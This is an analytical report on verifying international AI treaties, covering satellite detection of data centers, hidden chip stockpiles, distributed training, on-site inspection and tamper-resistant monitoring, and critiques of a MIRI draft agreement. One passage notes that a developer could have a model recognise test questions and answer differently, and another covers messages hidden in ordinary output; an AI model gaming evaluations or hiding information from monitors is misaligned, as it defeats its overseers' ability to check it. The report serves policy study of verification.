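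A secret data center needs builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk. For illustration, suppose 200 people know what the site is for, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of telling a foreign government in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or 63 percent. With 20 people, it is about 10 percent. This is one reason small sites are harder to find.

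These calculations again assume that people act independently, but a government lowers everyone's chance of leaking at once if it screens employees carefully and punishes leaks severely. A scandal or an attractive offer of asylum might raise everyone's chance.

The UN brief lists whistleblower protection among its verification methods, because protected employees can credibly confirm or contradict what their employers say. This protection works best in countries with independent courts. Elsewhere, an engineer would probably have to contact a foreign intelligence service, and the evidence would reach other governments only if that service chose to share it.

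AI could make human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available but will also produce large amounts of disinformation. If anyone can generate a convincing satellite image, a trusted person who has been inside a suspected data center becomes more important. The article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make it harder for those officers to meet their sources.

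Human sources can tell analysts things that satellite images don't show, such as whether a building holds AI chips or bitcoin miners. They can also be mistaken or dishonest. A tip is most useful when it includes an address that satellites can photograph, so that analysts can compare the images with the source's description.

### How much compute a country could hide

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China to put nearly all AI chips into monitored data centers. A supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could keep out of these data centers.

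The supplement assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that China's diversion and the United States' execution of its side of the plan are both competent. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the reasoning more simply. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and parts of the plan, says that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The 1.5 percent left hidden is close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's range.

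Alexander then says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips were in monitored sites. This doesn't follow if the supplement's percentages refer to the world's compute. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 9 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so 1.4 percent of the world's compute would be about 15 percent of China's. American officials could still be right to accept the agreement, but the gap in China's declaration would be much larger than Alexander's figure suggests.

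A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the supplement's range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000. At 40 percent utilization, that many H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under an hour and a half and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about two months. The project would therefore break every training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

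This is tolerable under Plan A because monitored AI projects would continue. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development, roughly 200 times the secret project's compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a covert project could not keep pace. He also said about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

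That calculation is less certain than the chip count because it also depends on how quickly algorithms improve and how many of the improvements reach the secret project. A team that could copy better methods from the monitored projects would need less compute to catch up, so Plan A restricts algorithmic progress more tightly than compute growth. The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

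The reassurance also depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, the secret project would compete with much larger legal ones that keep improving. If an agreement instead halted advanced AI development, no legal projects would stay ahead of the secret one, so governments would have to find a much larger share of the hidden chips to be equally safe.

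## What outside observation cannot show about AI

Suppose analysts have found and accurately measured a data center similar to one of the buildings at Abilene, with 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 123,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, the chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 24 days. The cooling towers would look the same whether the chips spent 100 days on one training run of about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, on 40 runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or only on answering customers' questions.

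*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes a "large leap" from locating a data center to determining how it is used. Missile silos were easier to verify because the Interim Agreement limited the silos themselves, so a new one broke the agreement whether or not it held a missile. Most proposed AI agreements would permit data centers but restrict what operators do in them.

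A treaty could avoid the problem by counting every large data center as a training site, much as SALT II counted every SS-19 as carrying multiple warheads. Analysts would then only have to find the buildings. But a limit on training sites would also restrict data centers that only serve customers, which would make the treaty much harder to accept.

### What happens inside the building

The owner of a data center may not be its user. Daily satellite images of the first Colossus site, for example, could not have shown that Anthropic had arranged to use all of xAI's capacity there. An agreement with separate limits for different companies, or for civilian and military projects, would need contracts or other records to establish who was using the chips.

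Training is also hard to distinguish from inference. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to *Summary*, a guide to verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Large training runs need very fast connections among the chips, but those run through cables inside the building. The pattern of power use offers another clue, but a meter has to record it continuously. A heat-sensing satellite captures only the moment when it passes overhead.

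The size of a training run is even less certain. Satellite images give at best a ceiling, because a site can't do more work than its chips allow. For Huawei's campus at Horinger, Epoch AI's 90 percent range was 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Over 100 days at 40 percent utilization, the ceiling would be between 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The largest actual run could be any size below that.

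Compliance with safety rules leaves no visible trace. An agreement might require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or to block certain requests. Foreign experts could question a public model over the internet, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss models that a company or government uses privately. A dishonest developer might also recognize the test questions and have the model answer them differently.

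Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn more by hacking or recruiting insiders. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) doubt that these methods can give reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers. They expect a state acting alone to learn the "broad shape" of another's activities, such as its investments in compute and power.

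### Fewer chips for the same ability

Satellites are best at finding large sites, but developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this by placing models on a single scale of capability. Multiplying training compute by *e*, about 2.7, adds 0.168 units on that scale. Better algorithms add about 0.297 units a year even if compute stays the same. A year of better algorithms is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

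exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

so a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train one year would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next.

This rate is very uncertain. The study's estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, with a central estimate of ninefold for the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an older estimate of two- to sixfold, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper for MIRI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

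Even the low estimates matter for monitoring. If an ability requires 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, a developer could reach it in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s, which would draw about 29 MW. The table shows how soon, without any improvement in chips, the necessary site would shrink below 10 MW, where Clymer's classifier began to miss data centers, and below 1 MW, where a data center can pass for a hospital or a supermarket.

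| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the site is below 10 MW | Time until it is below 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 37 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 23 months |
| 9-fold | 6 months | 18 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 10 months |

These times may be too short for a small secret project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more when a developer has more compute, so a project with a few hundred chips may not benefit from all of the measured progress.

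The most advanced models will probably still need conspicuous sites for some time, since the compute used to train them has grown about fivefold a year. Satellites could help governments monitor the leading developers even after small sites can reproduce older abilities. Baker and colleagues think verification probably can't keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They suggest using it to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defenses.

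A government could instead keep lowering the compute threshold. If training became six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years to block the same ability. A site with 1,000 chips could do that much training in under three months.

A training threshold also doesn't limit what people do with a finished model. Some models become more capable when given more compute for each answer. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer trains a prohibited model and then promises to delete it, other governments may have no way to confirm that every copy is gone.

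### Training across several sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several data centers. Chips in an ordinary run exchange results constantly, which is much easier inside one building. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results, so they exchange far less data.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), another MIRI paper, cites a proposal by Sevilla and Troynikov to connect 23 large data centers with 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable. Together the centers would draw 10 gigawatts, and spreading that load across sites would let a developer get around the limits of any one local power grid. Satellites could probably find all 23 data centers but could not show that they were training a single model.

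Small sites are a more serious problem. Rahman agrees that nobody can hide a data center large enough to train the most advanced models. But Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed several existing and proposed training thresholds by using many sites too small to require registration.

The simulation extrapolates from much smaller published experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Rahman describes a later example, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether such projects can keep up with the leading developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if they can, large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

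Rahman's remedies include tracking chips, examining financial records, encouraging whistleblowers and requiring registration based on a site's memory as well as its computing speed, but not sharper satellite images. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that dividing a training run will cost developers very little, and conclude that verification would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

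### Which limits can be checked from outside

American officials once sorted possible missile limits by what their sensors could measure. The table sorts possible AI limits in the same way, starting with the easiest to check from outside. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence so far and assume analysts have no help from the country they are observing.

| Proposed limit | Verifiable from outside? | Main reason |
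|---|---|---|
| Ban on building large data centers | Mostly | Construction is visible, though converting a factory gives less warning |
| Number of large sites | Mostly | Sites well above 10 MW are difficult to hide |
| Power capacity of a known site | Roughly | Cooling and electrical equipment is outdoors |
| Complete shutdown of a known site | Probably | Fans, vapor and heat reveal that a site is running |
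| Number of H100-equivalents at a site | Poorly | Old and new chips can use the same cooling equipment |
| Ban on training, with inference allowed | No | The same chips can do both |
| Maximum FLOP for a training run | No | Images give only a ceiling, and a run can use several sites |
| Limits on capability, or required safety tests | No | Only public models are open to outside testing |
| Ban on research into better algorithms | No | Much of the work needs only people and modest experiments |

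Some laws already set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency rules above 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators don't need satellites to enforce these laws because they can demand records from a company and penalize it for lying, but a foreign government can do neither unless an agreement allows it.

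Research bans are the hardest to check. Barnett suggests keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and the method would be much less useful if AI systems did the research. A state might also refuse to open a classified laboratory that does no AI research, which would leave its rivals suspicious.

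### What inspectors and instruments could add

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that a declared computation happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did no other significant work, and that there are no secret data centers. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. Satellites can help with the search for secret data centers, though the study treats even that as a supplement to better methods.

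The study proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle address all four tasks. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with employees, and national intelligence. Only national intelligence can work without the monitored country's cooperation. The table shows what the main forms of access could add. It includes inspections, which the study counts as a supplement.

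| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips, and signs of tampering | Available almost immediately, with consent |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in accounts of a site's work | Available soon, but reliability is unclear |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether chips did more work than the operator declared | Methods for interpreting the data are incomplete |
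| Network taps | What data entered or left a group of chips | Similar commercial devices exist, but not a proven treaty system |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a declared computation produces the recorded result | Tested on small models |
| Reports from chips | Which programs and data a chip used | Some features are on sale, but their security is doubtful |

Inspection would settle what satellites leave most uncertain about a known site. An inspector at Horinger could count the servers, read their labels, and install cameras to show whether anyone later moved them. But a rack of servers looks much the same whether it is training a model or running one.

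Power meters could help inspectors compare the work a site did with the work its operator declared, but measurement error could hide some undeclared work. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for their work to within 5 percent. The work of 5,000 chips could then go undetected. In 100 days, those chips could perform 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the European threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore think such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

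Network taps and re-running computations could give more precise evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, combines the two. A tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of servers and computes a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them. The foreign government receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

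Later, the foreign government selects some hashes at random. The operator supplies the matching data to an isolated group of computers inside the data center, which includes machines that each side trusts. These computers re-run the declared computation, compare the output with the record and check whether the work was allowed. They release only a minimal result, so the foreign government never sees the model or its users' messages.

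Random sampling makes it practical to check an operator's records. If the operator falsified 0.1 percent of them and inspectors checked 3,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record would be 1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or 95 percent, however many records there were. This assumes that inspectors recognize every false record they check.

That assumption is hard to satisfy because AI chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. An honest re-run can therefore differ slightly from the original, so a dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on rounding. Earlier software that made results repeatable slowed the chips by about 20 percent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a different method, in which the operator records details such as the software version and how many requests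 the chips processed together, and the inspectors' computers use these details to reproduce the same rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters.

Training is harder to monitor than inference. For inference, a tap can surround a few hundred chips, but for training it might have to surround the whole cluster or record the much faster traffic between chips. No one has shown that devices for recording this faster traffic would be practical at scale. Taps also work only if the operator has no way around them, such as a hidden radio. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a detailed tap design but does not try to solve this physical security problem. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* deals with messages hidden in ordinary output. The more accurately a site's output can be predicted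 from the permitted computation, the less room there is to hide the results of a secret one.

Reports from the chips themselves would be the most direct evidence. A chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, and the signature would show whether anyone had altered the record. The UK AI Security Institute has used related security features in a pilot project to test AI models confidentially. But the chips belong to the party under inspection, and a government has far more resources for breaking their security than an ordinary hacker. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this kind of technology, across its own and AMD's versions.

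In *Part III* of a series on AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a separate security processor to each AI chip. They expect existing commercial designs to be too weak for international use, so states might have to design a new one together and supervise its production. Inspectors could test one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one.

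### Are existing methods enough for an early agreement?

Researchers disagree about how soon governments could rely on these methods. The UN brief, among the more optimistic sources, describes the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference as verifiable today or in the near future. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules for computations in data centers cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think separate monitoring devices might take only several months to design, build and install, while new security features inside chips would take several years to become common. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, but they think interviews and whistleblower programs could begin with little preparation.

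Part of the disagreement is about what an early agreement needs to detect. Cankaya argues that a site's total FLOP, or the share used for training, is too little evidence of whether the operator is secretly developing or using a prohibited model. The working paper therefore calls for evidence about each computation, from equipment that governments could install within weeks or months. A reader commenting on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the paper's online version, replies that an early system only has to produce a warning. The reader would rely mainly on patterns in measurements such as power use, which Baker and colleagues consider too coarse to verify compliance.

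A warning system would be quicker to build, but it would work only if the governments had agreed on how to investigate its warnings. Cankaya points out that an agreement would soon collapse if one side treated every technical fault as a violation. But if the other side could dismiss every warning as a malfunction, the system would deter very little.

Another reader, in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objects that Cankaya's design fails if a government can build data centers that the other side doesn't know about. Cankaya agrees that this is a very important problem but leaves it outside the paper's scope. Verifiers would therefore need chip tracking and a search for secret sites as well as taps and re-running.

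Existing methods are probably good enough to verify a very restrictive agreement. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. States could use satellites to check for heat and moving fans between visits. This would require little new technology, but the chips would no longer earn money. An agreement that banned large training runs but let data centers keep serving customers would require much better evidence from inside the data centers, and in June 2026 the systems for collecting it were still prototypes and working drafts.

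## How national technical means would be written into an AI agreement

The most detailed draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet. The draft is still useful for testing how clauses from nuclear treaties would work for data centers.

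### What the MIRI draft would limit

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
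| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. MIRI calculates that sixteen of these chips would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, even with fast 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization.

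Satellites could check very little of this directly. An appendix to the MIRI draft rates satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and somewhat useful at 1,000. It gives no rating at 100 or below. The smallest cluster that satellites could reliably find is about 625 times the size of the smallest one a party would have to declare. A government could keep 10,000 H100s in 625 groups of 16 without having to declare any. Article V prohibits connecting such groups or moving chips among them to evade the rule, but a satellite couldn't detect either.

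MIRI would fill the gap with sales records, mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers. Investigators would also check sites that use unusual amounts of power, which might mean visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody had turned it into a data center.

The appendix starts with the sites that satellites can find. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would spend up to two years finding the rest. But Article V gives each country only 120 days to locate all its covered clusters and move them into declared sites. A cluster of 50 chips that the authorities had not found by day 121 would violate Article V while still being on schedule under the appendix. Negotiators would have to choose one timetable, and the longer one is more realistic.

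### Who would see the evidence

The draft creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to receive declarations and coordinate monitoring. Under Article X, the two governments would also conduct their own verification through their existing intelligence agencies. MIRI expects both to insist on this. The technical body would depend on their intelligence because giving it comparable spying capabilities would be unprecedented.

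The technical body would have to give Washington and Beijing everything relevant to compliance that it received or produced, without filtering it. But governments could generally choose whether to share their intelligence with the body.

This would discourage anyone from sharing evidence. Suppose Japan photographed a suspicious building in China and gave the pictures to the technical body. The body would have to pass them to China, which could then learn how much Japanese satellites see and start emptying the building. Japan would probably show the pictures privately to the United States instead. American agencies would have the same reason to keep their best evidence to themselves.

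The arrangement is even more dangerous for whistleblowers. Article X promises to protect their identities and offers them asylum, but it could require the technical body to send a Chinese engineer's report to her own government. Even without her name, the details might identify her. The draft therefore needs a rule that lets whoever supplies information decide who else may see it. Allied intelligence services commonly use such a rule, and MIRI cites it as a precedent but does not include it in Article X.

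Article IV has a related problem. It requires a party that discovers a prohibited training run, "whether through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise," to report it to the technical body and halt it. This makes sense for runs on the party's own territory, but the wording does not exclude runs elsewhere, so an American agency that detected a secret Chinese run might have to reveal the discovery to China.

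### From suspicion to inspection

Any party could request an inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Twenty might be enough if analysts first compared several kinds of evidence. In the earlier example of a search through 100,000 buildings, checking satellite leads against power records left about 14 sites to investigate.

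The consensus requirement is a more serious weakness than the annual limit because it lets the United States and China each veto inspections of their own sites. MIRI modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

Article XII, by contrast, does not require a vote before a party uses force, so the procedures would make it easier for the United States to attack a Chinese data center than to inspect one. A party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy AI hardware, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. The council would review the action afterward, but an attacker that was a council member could block an adverse finding.

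MIRI argues that countries would defend themselves with or without such an article, and that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence. But the threat should not be easier to carry out than an inspection. The simplest fix would be to give each side a fixed number of inspections a year that need no vote, as the INF Treaty and START I did for declared sites.

### The 1972 clauses applied to data centers

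Article X of MIRI's draft agreement copies the ABM Treaty's bans on interference and deliberate concealment almost word for word, but leaves out the treaty's exemption for existing construction practices. MIRI uses the term "national technical means" to make the draft easier to compare with older treaties, but notes that some governments may have abandoned the term. The draft defines it to cover satellite, aerial, signals, thermal and cyber capabilities, which is broader than the accompanying commentary suggests.

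Many features that make data centers hard to observe have ordinary purposes, so under a ban on "deliberate" concealment, an accuser would have to prove that the owner chose a feature in order to hide something. Removing the word "deliberate", as the INF Treaty did, would make the ban too broad, since even an ordinary roof impedes verification by satellite.

Restoring the exemption for existing practices would help only a little. Amazon's standard data centers already have no obvious external fans, so a ban on indoor cooling might force the company to rebuild them. But if the treaty exempted the design as an existing practice, a Chinese company could copy it for a secret site. A list of specific practices, such as the rules below, would probably work better than a general ban.

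| Practice | Ordinary reason | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Roof over a data hall | Keeps out the weather | Permitted |
| Indoor cooling equipment | Less noise, dust or heat damage | Permitted at existing sites; new sites must declare their cooling capacity and accept an inspection |
| Underground hall | Protection from drones and missiles | Permitted if the owner declares it before digging and leaves the heat exhausts visible |
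| Land purchase through a shell company | Hides plans from competitors | Permitted if the treaty's register names the site and its operator |
| Encrypted communications | Protects customers and trade secrets | Permitted |
| Jamming of drones | Protection from attack | Permitted if it does not affect satellites |
| Camouflage nets or dummy equipment | None | Prohibited |

Permitting encryption would avoid repeating the SALT II dispute over which missile data a party could withhold. Verifiers would lose little, since intercepted communications probably don't reveal much about training anyway.

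A treaty could also include a cooperative measure for thermal-imaging satellites. On request, an operator would run a declared data center at a stated power level while the other side's satellite passed overhead. Analysts could use the image to calibrate their estimates of power use at similar buildings.

Cyber operations are the hardest to fit into the old clauses against interference and concealment. Hacking might reveal what a data center's chips are doing, which satellites cannot. Suppose an American agency has hidden software in the power-management system of a Chinese data center. Deleting the software could count as interfering with American national technical means, and fixing the security flaw before the agency exploits it could count as concealment. No government would agree to leave its data centers open to foreign hackers, especially when the same networks may hold the weights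 of its best models.

The same access could be used for an attack. Software that can read a cooling controller may be able to shut it down, and Article XII lists cyber sabotage among the actions a party may take. MIRI's examples of earlier protective actions include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that reportedly destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. An operator who finds unfamiliar code in a cooling system can't safely assume it is there only for verification.

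The draft protects only those means that comply with international law, but governments disagree about whether hacking into computers abroad to spy violates the target country's sovereignty. Each side could therefore claim that its own hacking is protected and the other's is not.

A safer definition would leave out "cyber." The two countries would keep spying on each other's networks, but neither would have promised to tolerate it. The treaty could separately prohibit sabotage of the power, cooling and monitoring equipment at declared sites. MIRI would then have to narrow Article XII, which permits such sabotage against a violator.

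### Agreements between two countries or many

The clauses would be simplest in an agreement between the United States and China alone. Both have advanced reconnaissance satellites, so each could search the other's territory without relying on an international body. However, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that both countries' developers use large amounts of compute in third countries. The United Arab Emirates, for example, would not have promised to keep an American company's data center there visible or not to interfere with Chinese satellites.

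A multilateral agreement could bind those governments too, but its members would have very unequal access to evidence. Russia, France, Japan, India and Israel are among the countries with their own imaging satellites. Most others would have to buy images or trust an ally. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would automatically receive the technical body's data, so a member such as Brazil might have to accept their word that both were complying.

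This mixture of rules comes from two traditions. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, distinguishes arms control, in which states check one another's weapons, from nuclear safeguards, in which the IAEA checks that civilian programs stay civilian. It notes that AI researchers often move freely between the two. MIRI combines arms control between the United States and China with something closer to safeguards for everyone else.

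Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a purpose-built international inspectorate for a multilateral treaty. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an international organization's inspectors 47 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections.

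Their proposed organization would resemble the one that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, along with any measurements that operators volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and respond to requests from member states. Unusual patterns in the data could also trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation. The researchers consider this important because states rarely demand an inspection of a country with a powerful protector.

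| | US–China agreement | MIRI draft | Alva Myrdal Centre proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two | As many as possible, led by the United States and China | Many |
| Main source of evidence | Each side's national technical means | Declarations, inspections, and American and Chinese intelligence | An international monitoring network |
| Who receives the evidence | Each side keeps its own | The United States and China | Member states, on terms still to be negotiated |
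| How an inspection of a suspected site starts | However the two sides agree | Consensus of the Executive Council | Automatic alert or a state's request |
| Main weakness | Data centers in third countries | Either leading country can block an inspection | Undeclared sites may not appear in the data |

Automatic alerts would remove the veto that weakens the MIRI draft, but they could trigger too many inspections. If the network monitored 1,300 sites, about as many as the IAEA visits, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each month, it would trigger 156 unnecessary inspections a year. The inspectorate for chemical weapons has only about 100 inspectors. An AI inspectorate might also struggle to hire, because existing inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 or more.

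The network would also depend heavily on data that governments and companies report. An undeclared data center with its own generators might never trigger an alert. States would still need national technical means to find it, and a state that found it would have to decide whether to share the evidence. The automatic system would therefore solve the problem of accusation mainly for sites that countries have already declared.

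### The risk of giving an enemy a target list

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A source in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

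Article V requires a register of each cluster's location, chips and connections. Governments might refuse to declare their data centers for fear of helping an enemy attack them. Brookings notes that a large computing cluster can be taken offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators, the same parts that satellite analysts look for. MIRI deliberately accepts part of this risk. It wants chips gathered into fewer sites partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if the owner broke the agreement.

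This objection is weak for the largest sites. Iran found Amazon's data centers without an AI treaty, and Epoch AI already publishes the locations of many others. The objection is stronger for small and military sites, which an enemy might not otherwise know about. Governments could keep the register confidential, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile-site coordinates under START I. A register covering only sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would reveal less, but it would also give up the control over small clusters that MIRI proposes.

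The risk of concentrating chips in a few places also depends on geography. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home territory, which gives them some protection. Countries within easy range of an enemy's drones would face a greater risk.

A treaty could also prohibit attacks on declared data centers, which would give governments a reason to declare them. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement about their nuclear facilities in 1988, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. The prohibition would conflict with Article XII unless the protection ended when a party committed a serious violation, and it would not bind a country outside the treaty.

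The Iranian strikes also make concealment harder to judge. After such an attack, an operator has good reason to put servers underground or cover its cooling equipment. Requiring the operator to declare this work beforehand is more useful than arguing about its motives afterward.

### Demands for certainty

Panda warns against building verification around the worst case. Governments find it hard to set aside the most frightening scenarios when a technology could have terrible consequences. But a country that insists on detecting every possible violation may demand access that no rival will grant. In Panda's account, the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology also limited what governments could verify.

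Article II of the MIRI draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. A university that trained a weather model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without permission would fall under this presumption, and its computers might become a lawful target under Article XII.

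MIRI argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a large margin of safety. Anyone who accepts that estimate has good reason to want near-certain verification. But national technical means cannot provide it for clusters of 17 chips, so the agreement would need very intrusive inspections and controls on research, which would make it much harder for governments to accept.

Monitoring can never prove that no secret project exists, and Daley argues that trying to remove this doubt can make an agreement less likely. A government that fears espionage restricts access to its data centers, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage.

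As analysis improves, a series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and records of chip purchases. Daley therefore wants "filterability," a system that separates information about compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected country check what information left the site. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

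Article X, by contrast, prohibits the technical body from filtering what it gives the United States and China. Daley's argument is a strong reason to change that. Satellites add little to the fear of espionage, because they photograph a country whether or not it signs the treaty. But no treaty can control what an intelligence agency infers by combining its own images with treaty data, so the treaty should let the technical body release only the data that verification requires.

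Daley would have verification aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, which is more modest than proving that there is none. How serious a violation is depends on the agreement's compute limit. A site with 10,000 H100s would need years to reach a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so governments could tolerate missing it. They could not tolerate missing the same site if the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because it could exceed that in days.

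His own example is an agreement that would let development continue but require advance notice of large training runs. It depends on both countries wanting warning of each other's progress. A country that expected its lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage would have little reason to join.

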